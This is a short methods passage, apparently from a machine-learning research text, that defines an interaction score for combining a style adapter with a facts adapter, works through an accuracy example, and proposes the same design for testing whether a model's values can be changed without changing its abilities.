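$$I = s(F, K) - s(F) - s(K) + s(\text{base})$$

Suppose accuracy is 25% for the base model, 25% with the style adapter and 65% with the facts adapter. If it is still 65% with both adapters, $I$ is zero and the style has not interfered with the facts. If it drops to 50%, $I$ is −15 points. Researchers should score facts by the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answer options. Otherwise, a style that hid correct answers from the grader would look like a loss of knowledge. They would then repeat the comparison with a measure of style to see whether the new facts disturbed the style.

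The same design would work for values if a safety-trained token replaced the style adapter and mathematics replaced the facts. It would show whether developers can change a model's values without changing its abilities, and they wouldn't first have to decide whether values count as form or content.
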